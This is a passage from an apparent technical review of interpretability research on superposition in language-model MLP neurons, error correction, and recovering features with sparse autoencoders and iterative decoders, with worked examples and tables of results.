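inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. Within each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent between the smallest model and the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. For Goodfire's model, the share was about 12 percent when inneratom-ai ranked all active neurons together, including those of an expert that every token uses and that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched.

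We cannot tell from these shares how many neurons each feature uses. With random codewords, 320 of 4,096 neurons would be on if the active features' codewords contained about 333 neurons in total, counting a neuron once for each codeword it is in. There could be 333 active features with one neuron each, or 60 active features with five or six neurons each. The measurements fit a layer without sharing and a sparse code equally well.

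These results are evidence against a Bloom filter with the best codeword length, in which half the neurons would be on, because even the smallest Gemma model needed fewer than half. The comparison is approximate, since a neuron in a language model can have a small activation that matters little, while a neuron in a Bloom filter is either on or off.

### Two concepts at once

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

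One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The inputs that activate it seem unrelated, but its output is the same, so the number of concepts researchers count per neuron can depend on whether they look at inputs or outputs.

Sparse coding also predicts that two of a neuron's features will rarely be active at once. Suppose a neuron belongs to the codewords of r features, each active independently on a share p of tokens. On average, m = rp of them are active on a given token. If at least one is active and m is small, the probability that two or more are active is about m/2. For a neuron with 100 features, each active on one token in 5,000, m is 0.02, so two or more would be active on only about 1 percent of the tokens where any are. With 1,000 such features, the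 figure would still be only about 10 percent.

Shone and Dunlap's result therefore limits how often unrelated features use the same neuron at the same time, but it doesn't rule out a neuron coding many features at different times.

Cammarata's estimate is a stronger challenge because it covers a neuron's behavior across many inputs. N neurons have 2N poles. If each pole served exactly one feature and every feature used w poles, there could be only 2N/w features. With codewords of five poles, that limit is 0.4N, fewer than half as many features as neurons. By contrast, in the network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained to compute 100 functions, each neuron serves about 11 features. If a job is the same as a feature, most neurons in Qwen3-32B are not shared among features in this way.

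But a neuron with one job may still help code many features. A neuron for ships could belong to the codewords for the Titanic, ferries and submarines, with other neurons distinguishing them. Coding theory concerns how many codewords share a neuron and does not require them to be unrelated. Most of the codes in the theory are random, however, and would give a neuron an arbitrary mixture of features. Cammarata's evidence counts more against random assignment than against codewords in general.

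Models also seem to recall facts using combinations of neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. The hand-built network for recognizing athletes similarly uses three neurons for each person and shares each neuron among several people. A thousand concept neurons have about 166 million combinations of three, so a model could distinguish far more facts than it has neurons. Whether to call this superposition depends on whether each fact counts as a feature or only the concepts do.

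In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. A readable neuron can thus be useful without containing all of a model's information about a concept.

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026), who helped develop the circuit-packing construction described earlier, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise, and that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the gain. Linsefors also notes that a method for splitting a model's weights into components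 found fewer active components in the MLPs than there were neurons. That count could be too low if the method merges components or misses rare ones.

### Evidence of error correction

If language models store or compute features in superposition, they may have to remove small errors before these build up over many layers. Earlier experiments found that small disturbances to a model's usual activations often have little effect. This resistance does not by itself show that the model responds differently to disturbances along feature directions than to disturbances along other directions.

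Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested for that difference in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026). They divided each disturbance into amounts $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ along candidate feature directions and modeled the response as a function of

$$\Big(\sum_i |a_i|^p\Big)^{1/p} .$$

If p = 2, only the overall size of the disturbance matters, not how it is spread over the features. If p is larger, a disturbance of the same size has more effect when it is concentrated on one feature than when it is spread over many. For p = 4, spreading a disturbance evenly over 16 features, with the sum of squares unchanged, halves the expression. A network that removes small errors from each feature separately should behave this way, because spreading the disturbance may make the error on each feature small enough to be removed.

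They found p above 2 for candidate directions taken from contrasts between inputs, from the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders, and from MELBO, which searches for directions with large effects on later activations. The result for contrastive directions held in six language models from different families. A toy model with built-in error correction showed the same pattern.

The contrastive and dictionary directions are more informative than the MELBO directions. MELBO looks for directions to which the model is especially sensitive, so mixing several of them might weaken the effect even without error correction.

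A value above 2 does not show that features outnumber neurons, either. A layer in which each feature has its own ReLU neuron with a negative bias also removes small disturbances along each feature and lets large ones through, although it has no superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim regard their results as evidence for both superposition and error correction, but the results support error correction more directly.

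Their findings could also fit Linsefors's view. If features overlap in the residual stream, an MLP neuron devoted to one feature could use its threshold to remove interference as it reads that feature. The model would then correct errors without sharing MLP neurons between features or needing the separate correction layers of Hänni and colleagues.

### Regular codewords in large models

None of these results identifies regular codewords or a combinatorial design in a large language model. Leverage cannot reveal them, because rotating the axes changes which neurons a feature uses without changing any leverage. Counting a neuron's jobs estimates how many features use it, but does not show which other neurons those features use. The perturbation experiments concern directions and do not reveal codewords either.

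To test for codewords, a researcher would need features found independently of the neurons and a rule for deciding which neurons each feature uses. A dictionary could supply the features, but its size and sparsity would affect the results. In the small networks, the rule came from a gap between large and small weights. The researcher could then compare codeword lengths, the number of features per neuron and repeated pairs of neurons with those of a random code of the same size.

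An exact design would also bring little benefit in a wide layer. Suppose 100,000 features each use five random neurons out of 10,000. Only about two in a million pairs of features share more than one neuron, compared with 7 percent for 100 features on 50 neurons. A packing would remove these few overlaps, but training would put little pressure on the network to form one.

An equal number of features per neuron would be easier to detect. In the same random code, that number would average 50 with a standard deviation of about seven, whereas in a regular code it would be exactly 50 for every neuron. But real features differ greatly in how often they occur. To keep collisions rare, a network should balance how often each neuron is in use, which could mean giving one neuron a few common features and another hundreds of rare ones.

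## Recovering features from released models by sparse decoding

To look for codewords in a released model, a researcher first has to find its features. Compressed sensing recovers the feature values f from the activations h when the code W is known. For a language model, W is unknown, so the researcher also has to learn it from a large collection of activation vectors.

### Reading a known code and learning an unknown one

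*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) separates sparse recovery from dictionary learning. A good enough W guarantees sparse recovery, because basis pursuit then has only one sparse answer to find. Dictionary learning also depends on the data.

Without sparsity, dictionary learning has no unique answer. For any invertible F-by-F matrix A,

$$Wf = (WA)(A^{-1}f),$$

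so the code WA with the feature values $A^{-1}f$ explains the activations equally well. Sparsity excludes most of these alternatives, because $A^{-1}f$ usually has many nonzero entries. It cannot fix the order of the features, their signs or the lengths of their directions.

If only one feature is active at a time, the activations lie on lines through the origin, and each line gives the direction of one feature. If two are active at a time, the activations lie on planes. The plane of features 1 and 2 is not enough to determine either direction, since other pairs of directions span the same plane. But if feature 1 also occurs with feature 3, the two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. The data must therefore contain enough different combinations of features. If two features always occur together, at independent strengths, the researcher can find the plane they span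 but not their directions within it.

Dictionary learning also assumes that the activations are a linear function of the features. Klindt and colleagues support this assumption with identifiability theory, according to which networks trained for classification recover the variables behind their data up to a linear map. An earlier version of their paper, *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the idea with pictures of an elephant, a pink ball and both together. In a vision model, the activations for the first two pictures added up to approximately those for the third. The theory assumes that the activations determine the variables. When there are more variables than dimensions, a linear map can meet this condition only if the variables are restricted, for example by being sparse.

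### Recovering words from summed embeddings

In *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs*, Arora, Khodak and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of the first problem on trained vectors. They represented a document by the sum of its word embeddings. This sum equals Wf, where the columns of W are the word vectors and f counts how often each word occurs. They knew both W and f, so they could check how many words basis pursuit recovered.

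Arora and colleagues took 200 documents from each of two collections of movie reviews and used vectors with 50 to 1,600 dimensions. Vectors trained on Amazon reviews needed only half as many dimensions as random vectors for near-perfect recovery. This was surprising because training gives similar words similar vectors, so the resulting code has high coherence and cannot have the restricted isometry property. The advantage disappeared when they replaced the documents with random collections of words. With 200 dimensions, the trained vectors did better than random ones on real text but worse on random words.

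Their explanation uses the fact that word counts are never negative. Suppose there is a vector c whose inner product is exactly 1 with every word vector in the document and less than 1 with every other word vector. If nonnegative counts g produce the same sum h as the true counts f, then

$$\sum_i f_i = \langle c, h\rangle = \sum_j g_j \langle c, w_j\rangle \;\leq\; \sum_j g_j ,$$

with equality only if g uses no words from outside the document. The true counts therefore have the smallest total, and a nonnegative version of basis pursuit finds them as long as the document's word vectors are linearly independent. Geometrically, a flat surface touches the document's words and leaves the rest of the vocabulary on one side.

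Twelve directions spaced evenly around a circle show why such a code suits some combinations of features and not others. Neighboring directions overlap by 0.87, so the coherence is high. The decoder still recovers any two neighboring features exactly, because the line through the tips of their directions has all the other directions on one side. It fails on features 1 and 3. At strength 1 each, they add up to 1.73 times the direction of feature 2, so the decoder returns feature 2 alone, whose strength of 1.73 is less than their total of 2. This code works well on typical inputs if neighbors usually occur together, as the months of the year did in the Wikipedia data of Prieto and colleagues.

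Arora and colleagues confirmed that the trained vectors satisfied the condition more often than random ones, but they did not prove that training should produce this result. Basis pursuit also recovered some words whose vectors had a negative inner product with the document's sum, so closeness within a document does not fully explain the recovery. The size of the benefit also varied. At 300 dimensions, other widely used embeddings only matched random vectors on the shorter reviews but did better on the longer ones.

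*A Survey on Compressive Sensing* (2019) later used the same task to compare recovery algorithms. Research on language models has mostly moved on to the second problem. Unusual combinations may be the hard cases there too. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", which a network has to represent without the words that normally accompany Christmas.

### Why a one-step encoder falls short

A sparse autoencoder estimates the features with an encoder and rebuilds the activations from a learned dictionary D:

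$$\hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Eh + b), \qquad \hat h = D\hat f .$$

Basis pursuit solves a new optimization problem for every input, whereas the encoder applies the same matrix and a single ReLU to all of them. Statisticians call the encoder's approach amortized inference, because one training run replaces a separate search for each input. The amortization gap is the accuracy lost compared with the best sparse answer. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is sufficiently expressive and well trained.

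*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proved that a one-step encoder cannot close the amortisation gap when features outnumber dimensions, even if compressed sensing guarantees exact recovery. The bias does not change the result, so we can leave it out and let M = EW. Suppose the encoder is exact for every input with one or two active features.

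When only feature 2 is active, at value 1, the readout of feature 1 must be zero or negative before the ReLU, so $M_{12} \leq 0$. When only feature 1 is active, its readout must be 1, so $M_{11} = 1$. When both are active, the readout of feature 1 is $M_{11} + M_{12}$, which must also be 1, so $M_{12} = 0$. The same argument applies to every pair, so M is the identity matrix, which has rank F. But M has rank at most N, as in the rank-trace bound.

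In the 120-degree code, for example, reading each feature along its own direction halves the values when two features are active. Changing the weights to correct this would make the readout wrong when only one feature is active.

The theorem does not show that the gap is large, because it requires exact values on every sparse input, and an encoder may be nearly right on most of them. O'Neill and colleagues point out that their result is compatible with earlier proofs that one-step encoders work with high probability on random data.

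### Experiments with stronger encoders

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between the true features and their best matches. When the methods were given the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10 percent higher than the one-step encoder, and optimizing the feature values separately for each input scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding, which alternates between estimating the feature values and improving the dictionary, scored over 10 percent higher than the autoencoder. The encoder with a hidden layer had a slightly larger advantage with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

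On GPT-2, a more expressive encoder did better than a one-step encoder, but iterative decoding did not. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 directions on activations with 768 dimensions, and asked a language model to describe 500 features from each. Another copy of the model used these descriptions to predict where each feature was active. The median score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer, and about 0.6 for both the one-step encoder and the iterative method. The researchers suspect that they did not train the iterative method well enough.

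Vompa's IHT-SAE adds iterations to an ordinary autoencoder. The one-step encoder makes a first estimate and keeps only the k largest values. Each iteration then calculates the part of the activations that the estimate leaves unexplained, uses it to correct the values, and again keeps the k largest:

$$\hat f \;\leftarrow\; \mathrm{TopK}\big(\hat f + \eta\, D^\top (h - D\hat f)\big).$$

TopK also replaces any negative values with zero, and the step size η for each iteration is learned in training. In the 120-degree code with two features active at value 1, the first estimate is ½ for both. With η = 1, the next two iterations raise both estimates to ¾ and then ⅞, halving the error each time. With η = 2, a single iteration raises both from ½ to exactly 1.

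Vompa tested the method on one layer of CLIP, an image model, and one layer of Qwen3-4B, a language model. All the autoencoders had four times as many features as dimensions and a limit of 32 active features. The added loss is the increase in the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

| Decoder | CLIP, variance explained | CLIP, added loss | Qwen3-4B, variance explained | Qwen3-4B, added loss |
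|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.9989 | 0.100 |
| IHT, 4 iterations | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.9989 | 0.098 |
| IHT, 8 iterations | 0.758 | 0.023 | 0.9989 | 0.125 |
| IHT, 16 iterations | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.9988 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 iterations | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.9990 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, eight iterations cut the added loss by more than half. On Qwen3-4B, four iterations barely changed the loss, and further iterations increased it. Matching pursuit, which repeatedly finds the feature that best fits the remainder and subtracts it, helped on both models. Vompa attributes the difference to Qwen3-4B's few very strong features, which matching pursuit can remove before they distort its estimates of the weaker ones.

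These comparisons don't isolate the decoder's effect, because each autoencoder also learned its own dictionary. Explained variance can also be a poor guide to added loss. On Qwen3-4B, all five methods had almost identical explained variance, but their added loss varied by a factor of three.

### When the learned directions are wrong

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the encoder or the dictionary causes more of the error. They trained autoencoders on synthetic data that lacked certain combinations of features, then tested them on the missing combinations. For example, the training data might pair feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, but never feature 1 with feature 3.

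An iterative decoder called FISTA recovered the features almost perfectly at every size tested when it was given the true dictionary. Replacing the autoencoder's encoder with FISTA while keeping its learned dictionary did not close the gap, because many of the learned directions were wrong. If a learned direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the true one, the part it misses has 0.6 times the feature's length. Even a perfect decoder has to assign this remainder to other features or leave it unexplained.

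Better encoders thus help most when the dictionary is already good. Classical dictionary learning, which uses FISTA during training, found better directions than the autoencoders in small problems, but both methods failed when there were many features. The classical method still had some success in real models, where Barin-Pacela and colleagues used a few recovered features at a time to predict properties of text. It did better than a standard autoencoder on all eight datasets for Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia-70M, it was the only method without labeled training data to beat predictions from the raw activations.

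### Autoencoders that stay near their random start

For released models, researchers usually judge a dictionary by how well it reconstructs the activations and by whether people can understand its features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these measures are enough.

One experiment used 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder tested explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the directions. One of the three came close to only three directions. The fourth type, which allows exactly 20 active features on each input, found 99.9 percent of the directions. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71 percent of the variance. The first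 three found 7 to 9 percent of the features and the fourth found 43 percent, mostly the common ones.

This test is demanding, since k log(F/k) is about 101 even before multiplying by its constant. Recovering the feature values exactly would probably be difficult even with the true dictionary. But the fourth type succeeded, which shows that the directions could be learned, at least when all features were equally common.

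Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B. In one version, every dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These restricted autoencoders explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for unrestricted ones. Their scores on the other tests were also close to those of the unrestricted autoencoders, at 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting properties of text, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

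The restriction is loose enough for the dictionary to learn a great deal. A direction can turn up to 37 degrees and still have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point. One that starts perpendicular to a useful feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, compared with about 0.02 for a typical pair of random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space.

Completely frozen random directions are a stricter test, and they did noticeably worse, explaining 58 percent of the variance and scoring 0.57 to 0.62 for editing facts. But they could match the fully trained autoencoder at predicting properties of text, with both scoring 0.70 in one comparison.

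The 58 percent figure is less impressive than it looks, because a large dictionary can fit almost anything moderately well. In a calculation that is not in the paper, 160 directions, about the number active in this comparison, were chosen from 73,728 random ones to best match pure noise in 2,304 dimensions. With the best coefficients, they explain about 43 percent of the noise's variance. Good reconstruction therefore does not show that a dictionary's directions are the network's features.

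The higher interpretability scores on GPT-2 do not show that the encoder with a hidden layer found more of the model's real features, because dictionaries close to random can also score well on this kind of test. The uneven leverage of released dictionaries does not identify the correct directions either. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the tests without rejecting sparse autoencoders, and they recommend that any new method at least beat their restricted versions.

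### Whether later layers decode iteratively

Finding a feature with a strong decoder shows that the activations contain it, but not that the network uses it. For example, the sum of a document's word vectors can determine every word in the document, even if the classifier that receives the sum responds only to the document's general tone. O'Neill and colleagues report that this concern led earlier researchers to prefer simple encoders, but they consider that preference too restrictive because many layers of computation already go into producing a language model's activations.

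If later layers could decode iteratively, a network could store features more densely than any single layer can read. For a million features with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate from theory, ignoring constants, that iterative decoding needs about 920 dimensions and a fixed linear readout with a worst-case guarantee needs about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096, which is enough for iterative decoding but too few for the linear readout. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can decode iteratively, with successive layers performing the steps, but adds that nobody knows to what extent language models do so.

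Vompa's procedure would be hard for a network to copy, because each iteration keeps a separate estimate of every feature and a layer with fewer neurons than features has no room for them. The network would have to hold the estimates in superposition too, and their interference could undo part of the correction. It might instead refine only the features that matter for the next few layers, or a single step might be enough for typical inputs.

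To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher could look for features that an iterative decoder recovers but a one-step encoder misses, change them one at a time, and check whether the model's behavior changes as expected. Changing them individually matters because a group of nearly random directions can produce the right change even if none of them is a feature of the network. The fact-editing test doesn't rule this out, because it lets a trained mask select many features together.
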